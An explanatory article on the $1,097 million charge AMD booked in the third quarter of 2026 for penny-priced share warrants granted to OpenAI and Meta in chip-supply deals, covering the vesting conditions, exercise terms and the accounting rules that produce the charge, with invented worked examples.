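# AMD's $1.1 billion charge for the share warrants it gave OpenAI and Meta

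## What AMD reported and what led to it

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs processors for personal computers, game consoles and data centres. On 3 November 2026 it reported its results for the three months to 26 September, including a charge of $1,097 million, or $0.66 per diluted share, for warrants it had given to two customers, ChatGPT developer OpenAI and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Each warrant gives the customer the right to buy up to 160 million new AMD shares at one cent apiece if the customer buys enough of AMD's AI chips and AMD's share price rises far enough. The charge took no cash out of AMD. It is an accounting entry for a change in the warrants' estimated value, and AMD had made no comparable entry in the previous quarter, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026).

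Otherwise, the quarter was AMD's best ever. Revenue was a record $13.377 billion, 16% above the previous quarter (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told analysts it was the company's largest and most profitable quarter (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). The shares rose more than 5% in late trading that evening.

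AMD earned $2.428 billion in the quarter, or $1.46 a share, under GAAP, the generally accepted accounting principles that American companies must use to report earnings. Like many of them, AMD also publishes adjusted (or "non-GAAP") earnings, which leave out items that management considers a distraction from running the business. AMD leaves out the warrant charge and other items, such as the shares it gives employees as compensation, and its adjusted earnings were $3.471 billion, or $2.09 a share. The two measures are easy to confuse. Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, gave the quarter's net income as $3.47 billion, which is the adjusted figure.

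The table compares the quarter with the previous one (AMD, 2026) and the same quarter a year earlier (AMD, 2025).

| | July–Sept 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $9.2 billion | $11.5 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Data Center revenue | $4.3 billion | $6.7 billion | $8.5 billion |
| GAAP net income | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.4 billion |
| GAAP earnings per diluted share | $0.75 | $1.38 | $1.46 |
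| Adjusted earnings per diluted share | $1.20 | $1.66 | $2.09 |
| Warrant charge | none | none | $1.1 billion |

Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the gap between the two earnings-per-share figures widened from 28 cents to 63 cents. The warrant charge alone was 66 cents a share, so the other items that AMD leaves out of the higher figure must have added up to a small net gain. Subtracting one figure from the other therefore understates the cost of the warrants by about 3 cents a share.

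For the "diluted" figures, AMD divides its profit by a share count that includes some shares it has not issued yet. In the second quarter, that count was 1,659 million, made up of 1,632 million existing shares and 27 million from employee share plans. It included none of the 320 million shares under the two warrants.

### AMD's chips and its place behind Nvidia

AI data centres use two main kinds of processor. A central processing unit (CPU) runs the instructions in ordinary programs very fast. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the design also suits the arithmetic inside AI models. AMD sells data-centre CPUs under the name EPYC and AI GPUs under the name Instinct. The agreements with OpenAI and Meta depend on purchases of Instinct GPUs.

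Nvidia leads the market for AI GPUs, and Wheatley describes AMD as having spent years trying to win a share of it. AMD's record third quarter is weak evidence of how its GPUs are faring against Nvidia's. Its Data Center segment took in $8.546 billion, 97% more than a year earlier, and grew from 47% of revenue to 64%. But that segment includes EPYC CPUs as well as Instinct GPUs, and much of the growth came from CPUs. Su told analysts that sales of server processors to cloud companies and to other businesses had both more than doubled. She gave much of the credit to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision and use CPUs heavily.

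AMD's other businesses are smaller. Chips for personal computers and games brought in $3.722 billion, 8% less than a year before. Embedded processors, which go inside other manufacturers' equipment, brought in the remaining revenue, about $1.1 billion.

OpenAI and Meta had both worked with the MI300 and MI350 generations of AMD's Instinct chips before they signed these agreements. AMD began shipping the new generation, the MI450, in the third quarter of 2026. It also sells the MI450 in Helios, a complete rack (a tall cabinet) that combines the GPUs with AMD's latest EPYC processors, so customers don't have to assemble a system from parts. AMD and Meta developed Helios through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, and AMD told its shareholders in 2026 that the rack follows a specification from Meta. By the time of its November results, AMD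 could name Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as companies running work on the first Helios systems.

### What a gigawatt of chips is

Customers of this size state their orders in units of electric power. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly what one large nuclear reactor produces. An order for a gigawatt of chips is an order for enough equipment to draw that much power when it is all running, which means one enormous data centre or several big ones.

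The number of chips depends on how much power each one needs. If a GPU and its share of the surrounding equipment drew two kilowatts, a figure invented for illustration, one gigawatt would run 500,000 GPUs and six gigawatts would run three million. A commitment in gigawatts does not fix a price. It also does not fix an amount of computing, because newer chips generally do more work per watt. Both agreements cover several generations of Instinct, so the last gigawatt should provide considerably more computing power than the first.

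### How a warrant works

A share is a portion of a company's ownership, so someone who holds 10 of a company's 100 shares owns a tenth of it. A warrant is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy shares from the company at a fixed price, called the exercise price. The company creates new shares when the holder uses the warrant. Newspapers often call the OpenAI and Meta warrants "options", which is roughly right, though many options are contracts between investors over existing shares.

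Companies often attach conditions to a warrant. They may divide it into portions, called tranches, each of which vests when the holder and the company have met its conditions. Until then the holder has only the prospect of shares, but that prospect still has value. Accountants estimate the warrant's fair value, which is the price it would fetch if sold today, given its conditions and the current share price.

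As an example, an invented company called Marlow Ovens has 900 shares, which trade at $10. It wants a large bakery chain as a customer, so it grants the chain a warrant to buy 100 new shares at an exercise price of one cent per share. The first 50 shares vest when the chain has bought 20 ovens and Marlow's share price has reached $12. The other 50 vest when the chain has bought 40 ovens and the share price has reached $15.

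On the day of the grant, the chain pays nothing and Marlow still has 900 shares. A hundred shares would cost $1,000 on the market, but the chain may never buy enough ovens to get them, so an appraiser might put the warrant's fair value at $400. Some months later, the chain has started ordering and the shares trade at $11, so the appraiser now values the warrant at $700. If accounting rules require Marlow to treat the warrant as a liability, meaning something it owes, the $300 increase reduces its reported profit, although no cash has changed hands.

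Then the chain buys its twentieth oven, the share price reaches $12, and the first tranche vests. The chain exercises it, paying 50 cents for 50 shares worth $600. Marlow now has 950 shares. Later the chain reaches 40 ovens, the share price reaches $15, and the chain pays another 50 cents for 50 more shares, worth $750.

Marlow now has 1,000 shares outstanding and has received one dollar for the new ones. An investor who has held 90 shares from the start has gone from owning 10% of the company to 9% without selling any, which is called dilution. If the chain would have bought all 40 ovens anyway, Marlow gave away shares worth $1,350 on the days it issued them and gained no sales in return. If the warrant won the order, and the order is why the share price rose from $10 to $15, the investor owns a smaller percentage of a more valuable company and is better off.

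AMD's warrants follow this pattern, but OpenAI and Meta must also meet technical and commercial conditions before they can exercise vested warrants. The warrants are far larger relative to the company, and if all of them vest, OpenAI and Meta could own about a sixth of AMD.

### OpenAI in October 2025, Meta in February 2026

AMD and OpenAI signed on 5 October 2025 and announced the deal the next day. The announcement, which OpenAI (2025) also published, set out a plan for up to six gigawatts of Instinct GPUs over several years, beginning with one gigawatt of MI450 chips in the second half of 2026. AMD disclosed in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that OpenAI had made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt, either directly or through others. The remaining five gigawatts are planned but not committed. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report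 on its second quarter, AMD wrote that each customer "intends to deploy" up to six gigawatts.

AMD issued the warrant on the day of signing. The public announcement said the warrant was meant to align the two companies' strategic interests, but the contract calls it "a material inducement for OpenAI to enter into the Supply Agreement".

Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, expected the order to bring in "tens of billions of dollars" in revenue, when analysts were forecasting about $32.8 billion for AMD's total 2025 sales. How OpenAI would pay for it was less clear. ARY News' *AMD signs AI chip-supply deal with OpenAI* cited media reports that OpenAI had taken in around $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and had used up $2.5 billion in cash.

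Meta's agreement followed on 23 February 2026 and was announced the next day. Meta had already installed millions of EPYC processors as well as earlier Instinct chips, and the new agreement amended a purchase agreement from May 2023. The main terms match OpenAI's. AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) discloses a warrant for up to 160 million shares at one cent each, a binding commitment from Meta for the first gigawatt, and full vesting only if purchases reach six gigawatts. OpenAI has until 5 October 2030 to use its warrant, and Meta has until 23 February 2031.

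The hardware differs somewhat. AMD (2026) announced that Meta's first gigawatt would use a version of the MI450 customized for Meta's workloads and built into Helios racks. Shipments are due to start in the second half of 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the deal as a step toward diversifying the company's computing. For a buyer of AI chips in 2026, that largely means having a serious supplier besides Nvidia.

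### Why the charge came in the third quarter

AMD said in its second-quarter report that the warrants had not affected its results up to 27 June 2026, almost nine months after it issued OpenAI's warrant. It also said it would classify both warrants as liabilities until they met certain conditions, so it had disclosed the accounting treatment before it recorded any charge.

AMD began shipping MI450 chips in the third quarter, which was also the first quarter in which either agreement reduced its reported earnings. Dina (2026), in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*, reported that the new racks were operating at Meta by 28 October.

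The first tranche of each warrant depends on AMD delivering a full gigawatt, though, and the start of shipments is far short of that. In its third-quarter filing, which International Business Times cited, AMD confirmed that no shares had vested or become exercisable by 26 September under the warrants for which it had booked the $1.1 billion charge.

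## What OpenAI and Meta must do before they get shares

Neither OpenAI nor Meta had earned any shares by 26 September 2026, according to the AMD filing that International Business Times cited. A tranche of the warrants vests once the customer has bought enough chips and AMD's share price has reached a target. The customer can exercise that tranche only after meeting a set of technical and commercial conditions.

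AMD filed the text of OpenAI's warrant with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in October 2025, and filed Meta's, which has much the same wording, in February 2026. Each warrant runs to about a dozen pages, but the two schedules that would answer most questions, Exhibit E on vesting and Exhibit F on the conditions for exercise, contain only a title and some asterisks. AMD blanked out Exhibits A to D as well. In the Meta filing, AMD says that the missing information is not material and that it treats the information as private, though a timetable for issuing 160 million shares looks fairly material to existing shareholders.

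AMD also left the purchase agreements out of both filings, although the warrants use definitions from them. OpenAI's warrant, unlike Meta's, requires AMD to keep the warrant's terms confidential except where the law requires disclosure, and to let OpenAI comment on those disclosures beforehand.

### Buying the chips

OpenAI's first tranche of shares vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt of MI450 chips, and Meta's vests after its first gigawatt ships. More of OpenAI's tranches vest as its purchases grow, according to its joint announcement with AMD, and Meta's shares also vest in tranches. Each company has to reach six gigawatts to get all 160 million of its shares.

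AMD has not disclosed the number of tranches or their sizes. Six equal tranches, one per gigawatt, would each hold about 26.7 million shares, but the equal split is only an assumption. AMD had a reason to want larger tranches later, since the customers have committed only to the first of the six gigawatts, while OpenAI and Meta had a reason to ask for more shares early.

Under the published terms, the first tranche of shares requires AMD to have delivered one gigawatt to the customer, and the last requires six. Insider Monkey's *AMD (AMD) Could Issue 320 Million Shares at a Penny* incorrectly said in October 2026 that nothing vests until AMD has delivered six gigawatts to each customer.

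Meta's purchases count on shipment, when a rack leaves AMD or its manufacturer, and OpenAI's count on delivery, when it arrives. This makes little difference, though Meta's would probably count slightly sooner if the two companies placed identical orders. The public announcement used "deployment" for OpenAI's first tranche, which suggests chips running in a data centre, but AMD's filing, which is the better guide, uses "delivery". Under that wording, a gigawatt of chips still in crates because the building has no power would seem to meet the purchase condition, though perhaps not the technical ones.

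Neither company has to buy the chips itself, because purchases by its affiliates and by outside companies that the contracts call "Authorized Purchasers" also count. For example, OpenAI could earn AMD shares when a cloud company buys the chips and rents them to it. For Meta, an outside company's purchases count only if they are for the sole benefit of Meta or its affiliates. AMD's summary of the OpenAI warrant contains no such limit, though there may be one in Exhibit E.

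OpenAI and Meta must each take six gigawatts to earn all their shares, which is a lot before the warrants expire. OpenAI's warrant expires on 5 October 2030, about four years after AMD began shipping the MI450, so OpenAI would have to take nearly 1.5 gigawatts a year. Meta has until 23 February 2031 and would need to take about 1.3 gigawatts a year.

### AMD's share price

Each warrant also has share-price targets, which rise to $600 for the last tranche. AMD has not published the lower targets. AMD's *Form 10-K/A*, a corrected version of its 2025 annual report, gives a closing share price of $143.81 on 27 June 2025, about three months before the OpenAI deal. The $600 target is more than four times that price.

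AMD's shares reached the highest target, $600, in a little over a year. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reported on 7 October 2026 that the price had recently climbed above that level. Meta still did not qualify for all the shares, because it was nowhere near the required six gigawatts. AMD then closed at $504.80 on 30 October and $466.84 on 2 November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). The price fell nearly 18% over those two trading days, which left it 22% below the highest target.

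AMD has not published the rule that determines whether the October peak still counts. For example, Meta might buy its sixth gigawatt in 2029, when AMD's shares are trading at $450. If a price target stays met once the shares have reached it, Meta could collect the final tranche because of a brief peak in 2026. If the shares have to be at $600 when the purchases are complete, Meta must wait for the price to recover, and it loses the tranche if that hasn't happened by February 2031. AMD's summaries refer to "achievement" of the targets, which is weak evidence for the first reading.

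AMD has not published how it measures the price either. A short peak might pass a test that requires one trade above $600 but fail one that requires a closing price or a monthly average above $600. The warrants use a five-trading-day average to set the share price in a cashless exercise and a ten-trading-day average to adjust the warrant for dividends. Exhibit E may use either of these averages or a different measure.

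OpenAI must meet "stock performance thresholds" as well as price targets, according to AMD's filing on OpenAI's warrant and its annual report. The filing on Meta's warrant mentions only price thresholds. AMD has not explained what "stock performance thresholds" means. It could mean that AMD's shares must do better than a market index, or that the price must stay at or above the target for some period. Either would make OpenAI's tranches harder to earn than Meta's at the same share price.

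The share price is probably no longer the obstacle for the first tranches, though. Unless the early targets are close to $600, AMD's shares had already passed them by the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI and Meta were waiting for chips instead.

### Technical and commercial conditions

The public knows almost nothing about these conditions. Under AMD's two filings, the customer must fulfil "certain other technical and commercial conditions" before exercising each vested tranche, but Exhibit F, which lists them, is blank in both. The only real clue is in the announcement of the OpenAI deal, which describes them as the milestones "required to enable AMD deployments at scale".

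These conditions could include getting OpenAI's software to run well on AMD's chips, securing buildings and power for the chips, or signing contracts with the companies that will operate them, but these are guesses. The conditions could be easy enough that any serious customer would meet them while using the hardware, or demanding enough to delay a tranche for a year.

OpenAI and Meta cannot count on keeping vested shares, as an employee normally can. If OpenAI bought all six gigawatts and the share price passed every target, all 160 million shares would vest, but AMD would still cancel any tranche whose technical and commercial conditions OpenAI had not met by 5 October 2030.

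### Turning the warrant into shares

A customer that has met every condition can exercise all of a tranche or part of it, whenever it likes before the expiry date. It can pay in cash, and for the full 160 million shares at one cent each the bill would be $1.6 million. Or it can pay by giving up a few of the shares, which the contracts call a cashless exercise. The formula is:

X = Y(A − B) / A

Y is the number of shares the customer is exercising, A is the average share price over the previous five trading days, B is the exercise price, and X is the number of shares the customer receives. With Y at 160 million, an average price of $484 and an exercise price of $0.01:

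X = 160,000,000 × (484 − 0.01) / 484 ≈ 159,996,694

The customer gives up about 3,300 shares, worth $1.6 million, and keeps the rest. If the exercise price were $400, the same formula would leave it with only 27.8 million shares. Because the exercise price is one cent, each share under the warrant is worth almost exactly as much as an ordinary AMD share once the customer has met the conditions.

The one-cent exercise price equals the par value of AMD's shares, a nominal amount that companies assign to each share for legal purposes. Under the contracts, the exercise price cannot fall below par value.

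Paying in shares saves the customer little cash, but it can help the customer sell sooner. The SEC's Rule 144 lets holders resell unregistered shares to the public after a waiting period, and a holder that exercises without paying cash can generally count the time it has held the warrant towards that period.

AMD has to issue the shares within five business days, or later if the customer needs antitrust clearance. It must also keep enough shares in reserve. This should be easy, because AMD says that by 28 March 2026 it had issued about 1.7 billion of the 4 billion shares its certificate of incorporation allows. A customer that forgets to exercise its warrant loses nothing, because the warrant is exercised automatically on the expiry date for every share the customer could have claimed.

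Until it exercises the warrant, the customer has no vote and receives no dividends, but if AMD pays a dividend, the number of shares under the warrant goes up to compensate. For example, if AMD paid a special dividend of $4 a share when the average price was $484, it would multiply the 160 million shares by 484/480, adding about 1.33 million. At $480, the price after the dividend, the extra shares would be worth $640 million, the same amount that 160 million ordinary shares would have received in cash. The customer would still have to meet the conditions to get any of the extra shares.

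### How the two warrants differ

Meta signed four and a half months after OpenAI, and its lawyers seem to have worked from OpenAI's contract. Most clauses match word for word. The main differences are these:

| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| First tranche | Delivery of 1 gigawatt of MI450 chips | Shipment of 1 gigawatt of certain Instinct GPUs |
| Purchases by outside companies | Count if the company is an authorized purchaser | Count if also for the sole benefit of Meta or its affiliates |
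| Share-price conditions | Targets up to $600, plus "stock performance thresholds" | Thresholds up to $600 |
| Expiry | 5 October 2030 | 23 February 2031, with up to 180 more days if regulators have not yet approved an exercise |
| Who can receive the warrant without AMD's consent | OpenAI's parent and the parent's subsidiaries; outside investors in one special case | Companies that Meta controls |
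| Bank-run share sales the holder can demand | Three, at most one a year | One |
| End of registration rights | 5 October 2033 | 23 February 2036 |

Meta's 180 days apply only to shares that it has already earned and irrevocably committed to take. They don't give Meta more time to buy chips or to wait for a higher share price.

The special case for OpenAI comes from the Investment Company Act of 1940, which regulates investment funds in the United States. A company can fall under the act without meaning to if too much of its wealth is in other companies' shares, and a holding in AMD worth tens of billions of dollars might bring OpenAI under it. If OpenAI's lawyers cannot rule this out, OpenAI may transfer the warrant or the shares to institutional investors. These can include OpenAI's own shareholders, provided they do not compete with AMD. Whoever receives the warrant has to meet the same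 conditions.

OpenAI's warrant also opens with a notice that forbids pledging or hedging it, except where securities law allows. Pledging means borrowing against the warrant, and hedging means taking a second position that pays off if AMD's shares fall. The notice on Meta's warrant restricts sales and transfers but doesn't mention pledging or hedging. AMD may have included the words because OpenAI, unlike Meta, might want to raise money on its warrant early, but the difference could equally be an accident of drafting.

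### Selling the shares

The published terms don't require OpenAI or Meta to keep their shares. Once either company has exercised its warrant, it can sell the shares "at any time", subject to securities law, but it needs AMD's consent to sell to any person or company listed in Exhibit D. That list is also blank in the published terms, but it presumably includes AMD's competitors. The restriction doesn't cover ordinary stock-market sales in which the seller doesn't know who is buying. OpenAI must give AMD at least five business days' notice of a private sale of 10 million shares or more. Meta's threshold can be higher when trading in AMD's shares is heavy.

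AMD issues the shares without registering them with the SEC, so the holder cannot immediately offer them to the public unless an exemption such as Rule 144 applies. Each customer therefore also signed a registration rights agreement with AMD. It lets the customer add its shares to an offering AMD is already making (a "piggyback" registration) or require AMD to register a sale (a "demand" registration). AMD pays the registration costs, and the customer pays the banks' commissions.

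AMD can refuse a sale run by a bank if it would raise less than $100 million. It can also postpone a registration for OpenAI for up to 75 days, twice a year, if going ahead would disrupt an acquisition or force AMD to reveal confidential information early. OpenAI also agreed to hold sales run by a bank only when AMD's insiders may trade, unless it is selling because of the Investment Company Act.

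These rights are customary for a large investor, but they suggest that both customers wanted to be able to sell the shares and that neither promised AMD it would keep them.

### Options, warrants and gifts

The warrants, which some news reports call options, differ from the options that technology companies give their staff mainly in their exercise price. An employee option's exercise price is usually the share price on the day of the grant, so an employee who received one at $484 would gain $16 a share if the share price rose to $500. AMD's warrants have an exercise price of one cent, so a customer exercising them at that share price would gain $499.99 a share. If the share price then fell to $300, the employee would gain nothing by exercising, but the customer would still gain $299.99 a share on any tranche it had earned.

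Employees also earn their stock options by staying in their jobs, and those options are part of their pay. AMD and both customers agreed in the warrants to report them to the tax authorities as a discount on the chips, not as pay for services.

Exchange-traded options differ even more from these warrants. AMD is not a party to them and issues no shares when someone exercises one. An investor can resell one the same day, whereas neither OpenAI nor Meta can sell its warrant on a market.

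Judged by its exercise price, the warrant is closer to free shares than to either kind of option, but OpenAI has to buy a gigawatt of chips before it can get any shares. If AMD had simply given OpenAI 160 million shares in October 2025, OpenAI would have owned them and could have voted them that day, and it could have kept them without buying any chips.

### When a deal does not go to plan

If OpenAI stops at two gigawatts, it will have met its only binding commitment and will keep any shares it has received. The published warrant has no clause that lets AMD take them back. Assuming six equal tranches, and if OpenAI had met the other conditions, it would have about 53 million shares, a third of the total for a third of the chips. It would have fewer if AMD weighted the schedule towards the later gigawatts. The other tranches stay open until October 2030, so OpenAI could stop buying in 2028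 and resume in 2029.

AMD can end the purchase agreement "for cause", which normally means that the other side has seriously broken the contract. The customer then loses its right to all unvested shares, and to any vested shares for which it cannot yet exercise the warrant. It still gets the shares it could already have claimed, because the warrant is exercised automatically for them on the same day. What counts as cause depends on the purchase agreements, which AMD has not attached to the filings.

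Under the cancellation clause, the warrant ends only if AMD terminates the deal for cause or the expiry date passes. If OpenAI ended the deal because AMD had failed to deliver, the warrant would stay in force. That might not help OpenAI much, since it would still need to buy AMD's chips to earn more shares, unless Exhibit E makes some allowance for chips that AMD failed to supply.

If AMD split its stock by replacing each share with two, the warrant would cover 320 million shares instead of 160 million, each worth about half as much. The visible clauses adjust the number of shares and the exercise price, but here also they leave a gap, because they don't adjust the $600 target. Without an adjustment, that target would be equivalent to $1,200 before the split. Exhibit E presumably deals with this, since three companies' lawyers are unlikely to have missed it.

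Many warrants have a takeover clause, which might make all the shares vest at once or let the buyer cancel the warrant for a payment. The published text of OpenAI's and Meta's warrants has neither provision. AMD must notify the customer of a merger and may not use one to escape its obligations, and the contracts bind any successor. If a reorganization converts AMD's shares into something else, the customer may then exercise the warrant for whatever AMD's shareholders received. For example, if a buyer exchanged half of one of its own shares for each AMD share, OpenAI's warrant would cover 80 million of the buyer's shares.

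The conditions would presumably carry over as well, including the share-price targets. If a buyer paid $550 a share in cash, AMD's shares would stop trading and could no longer reach the $600 target. A customer with four gigawatts still to buy might permanently lose the last tranche, or might argue that the October 2026 peak had already met the target.

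## How the $1.1 billion charge arises

AMD booked a cost for the warrants in a quarter when neither OpenAI nor Meta had a right to any shares. Under US accounting rules, a company records the cost of a customer's warrant as it makes the sales that earn the customer its shares. AMD therefore had to start recording the cost when it began shipping MI450 chips, well before it had shipped a full gigawatt and the first tranche could vest.

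With each shipment, AMD takes part of the warrant's original value off its revenue, as if it had given the customer a discount. It then books a charge or a gain for the change in that part's value since it granted the warrant. The $1,097 million is almost certainly this change in value.

### Shares as a discount

If a shop sells an oven for $500 and gives the buyer $20 back, it has made a $480 sale. US accounting rules treat shares or warrants that a supplier gives its customer the same way. The supplier deducts their value from revenue unless they are payment for a separate product or service from the customer. AMD could perhaps have argued that part of Meta's warrant paid for design work on the Helios rack, but OpenAI's contract describes its warrant as an inducement to sign the supply agreement, which is much closer to a discount.

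A warrant that may or may not produce shares in 2030 is harder to measure than a $20 refund. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules, set out the method in *Accounting Standards Update 2019-08*. The supplier estimates the warrant's fair value on the day of the grant and deducts that amount from revenue gradually as it sells the goods.

In the earlier example, the invented company Marlow Ovens gave a bakery chain a warrant worth $400. Suppose the chain buys 40 ovens at $500 each. Marlow spreads the $400 over the order, or $10 an oven, and reports revenue of $490 for each one. It collects $20,000 in cash but reports $19,600 in revenue.

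The accountants deal with the two main kinds of condition separately. A share-price target affects their estimate of what each share under the warrant is worth, because the customer gets nothing if the price never reaches the target, while a purchase target affects how many shares they count. They can therefore count shares as earned once the supplier has made the sales that go towards them, long before the customer can claim those shares.

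### One valuation or many

If the warrant qualifies as equity, meaning part of the owners' stake in the company, the $400 is final and Marlow never has to value the warrant again. Even if Marlow's share price tripled, each oven would still bring in $490 of revenue.

If the warrant is a liability, Marlow has to value it again at the end of every quarter, a step called remeasurement, or revaluation in AMD's terms. Say Marlow has sold ten of the 40 ovens when the appraiser raises the warrant's estimated value from $400 to $700. Marlow has sold 25% of the order, so it books 25% of the $300 increase, a charge of $75. The rest affects its profit only as it sells the other 30 ovens, and by then the appraiser will have a different estimate.

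Marlow must record the $75 outside revenue, elsewhere in its income statement. The 2019 update requires this for changes caused by a supplier's share price after the grant. Otherwise, Marlow would appear to sell its ovens for less whenever its share price rose.

AMD treats both warrants as liabilities until they meet certain conditions, probably because the holders must meet technical and commercial conditions to exercise them. A warrant can generally count as equity if it depends only on the holder's service, the issuer's performance or the issuer's share price. If it also depends on anything else, the issuer must treat it as a liability. Some of the technical and commercial conditions could have this effect if, for example, they concern the customer's own buildings or software.

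This explanation also fits the word "until". Once a customer had met the conditions that kept a tranche out of equity, AMD could value that tranche one last time, move it into equity and stop remeasuring it. If the customer met them early, AMD would avoid recording several years of charges and gains on those shares, even if the customer waited until 2030 to exercise.

### How many shares AMD probably counted

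AMD did not revalue all 320 million shares. If it had recorded both warrants in full as liabilities, at even $100 a share, they would have added $32 billion, but its total liabilities at the end of June 2026 were $17.2 billion. The income statement and cash-flow statement that AMD published for the first quarter also had no warrant entry.

The charge is also far too small to account for all 320 million shares. It comes to $3.43 a share if $1,097 million is divided among them, while AMD's share price fell by about $38 on 2 November alone, according to closing prices in EconoTimes.

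The $1,097 million charge plausibly covers roughly 2.7 million to 5.5 million shares, less than 2% of the total under the warrants. This estimate assumes that the average value of a share under the warrants had risen by $200 to $400 since the grants. AMD's shares closed at $143.81 about three months before the OpenAI deal and passed $600 shortly after the third quarter ended.

If the customers earn their shares evenly, at about 26.7 million per gigawatt, the estimate would correspond to between 0.1 and 0.2 gigawatts of chips. That seems about right, because AMD had only just started shipping the MI450. The true number could be some way outside this range, because AMD may allocate shares to sales less evenly and the two warrants started from different values.

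### Where the cost goes

The 2019 update requires AMD to record the $1,097 million outside revenue. The charge is most likely in "Other income (expense), net", a line below operating profit. AMD uses that line for changes in the value of its guarantees on other companies' data-centre leases, and for gains and losses on its investments. If the charge is there too, it lowers AMD's net income but not its gross margin or operating profit.

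AMD presumably also started deducting the warrants' original value from revenue in the third quarter. This deduction is separate from the charge and probably smaller. If the shares had risen by $300 each, a $1.1 billion charge would imply that the accountants counted about 3.7 million of them. If each had been worth $100 at the grant, AMD would have deducted $370 million to arrive at its reported revenue of $13.377 billion. The share count and the $100 value are both guesses, but a deduction of a few hundred million dollars would be hard to notice in a quarter when revenue rose by $1.8 billion.

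The deduction also lowers adjusted earnings unless AMD adds it back. In its second-quarter results, AMD reported the same revenue, $11,536 million, under both GAAP and its adjusted measure. Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of the November results, said the warrants' fair-value adjustment did not affect adjusted results or free cash flow. This is consistent with a deduction from revenue, because the fair-value adjustment covers only changes in the warrants' value after the grant.

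### The 2025 clarification

The FASB returned to the subject in May 2025 with *Accounting Standards Update 2025-04*, five months before AMD signed with OpenAI. Companies had disagreed about how to classify purchase targets. Some treated them like an employee's obligation to stay in a job, and the rules let those companies assume that a customer would meet its target until it failed to. As a result, a supplier could cut its revenue for shares it never expected to issue, then restore it years later.

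Under the update, a target for a customer's purchases is a performance condition. The supplier deducts the value of the shares only if it judges that the customer will probably reach the target. The FASB extended the definition of a performance condition to cover some purchases by other parties. It also confirmed that a separate test, which normally limits how much uncertain revenue companies can report, does not apply to shares they give customers.

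AMD's accounting therefore depends partly on management's judgement. The one gigawatt that each customer has committed to buy is easy to call probable, but the other five gigawatts are only planned. If AMD decided that a customer was unlikely to reach a later target, it could leave that tranche out of its calculations for the time being. If it later changed its mind, it might then make a catch-up adjustment.

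The update is mandatory for financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, though companies may adopt it sooner. AMD's next financial year starts on 27 December 2026, so it must apply the new wording by the first quarter of 2027. The update doesn't end remeasurement or move the resulting charges into revenue.

### An invented example over three quarters

In an example with invented numbers, much rounder than AMD's, a chip supplier grants a customer a warrant to buy its shares for one cent each. Accountants value each share under the warrant at $100 on the day of the grant. By the end of the first quarter of shipments, 16 million shares count as earned and each is worth $150.

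The supplier subtracts 16 million × $100, or $1.6 billion, from its revenue. The shares have gained $50 each since the grant, so the supplier books a revaluation charge of 16 million × $50, or $800 million.

In the second quarter the supplier ships more chips, and another 8 million shares count as earned. Its share price falls, and the value of each share under the warrant drops to $120. The 16 million shares earned earlier are now worth $30 less each, which gives the supplier a gain of $480 million. The 8 million new shares are worth $20 more each than at the grant, which gives it a loss of $160 million. The supplier therefore reports a net gain of $320 million, even though the customer has earned more shares.

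In the third quarter, 8 million more shares count as earned and the value returns to $150.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares earned so far | 16 million | 24 million | 32 million |
| Value of each at quarter end | $150 | $120 | $150 |
| Deducted from revenue | $1,600 million | $800 million | $800 million |
| Revaluation | $800 million charge | $320 million gain | $1,120 million charge |
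| Liability at quarter end | $2,400 million | $2,880 million | $4,800 million |

As a formula, the revaluation in any quarter is:

Charge = N₁(V₁ − G) − N₀(V₀ − G)

G is the value of each share on the grant date. N₁ is the number of shares earned by the end of the quarter, and V₁ is the value of each share then. N₀ and V₀ are the same figures a quarter earlier. A negative result is a gain. For the third quarter in the table, the formula gives (32 million × $50) − (24 million × $20) = $1,120 million.

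Each share is worth the same in the first and third quarters, but the third-quarter charge is 40% larger. The 24 million older shares regain $30 each, which costs the supplier $720 million. The 8 million new shares add $400 million because the charge includes their full increase of $50 each since the grant.

### Why the charges could grow

A higher share price makes the deals look more expensive because AMD promised its customers a fixed number of shares rather than a sum of money. OpenAI can get 160 million shares whether they trade at $150 or $600. At $600, the shares AMD gives up are worth four times as much as at $150, and AMD records the difference in its accounts when it remeasures the warrants.

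The increase can even outpace the rise in AMD's share price. A share that depends on AMD reaching $600 is worth less than an ordinary share while that target looks distant, because the holder may never receive it. As AMD's price climbs towards the target, the ordinary share gains value and the gap narrows.

As a result, the warrants will tend to reduce AMD's GAAP profit most in the quarters when its share price rises most. If the share price collapsed, AMD would record gains on every share already counted.

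Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, expects larger revaluations in future. They could grow even if the share price does not rise, because the number of shares counted will increase with shipments. Chief executive Lisa Su expected a large increase in Helios deployments in the fourth quarter, according to the call transcript that Eastmoney published. AMD forecast revenue of about $17 billion for that quarter and growth of more than 80% in 2027, with data-centre AI chips growing faster than server processors.

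AMD's quarterly charge can rise even when its share price falls, if more shares count as earned. Suppose AMD counted 3.7 million shares as earned in the third quarter, each worth $300 more than at the grant. The charge would be about $1.1 billion. Suppose that by the end of the next quarter 15 million shares count as earned, but the share price has dropped and each is worth only $200 more than at the grant. The total increase since the grant would be $3 billion. AMD would already have booked $1.1 billion of that, so it would book another $1.9 billion.

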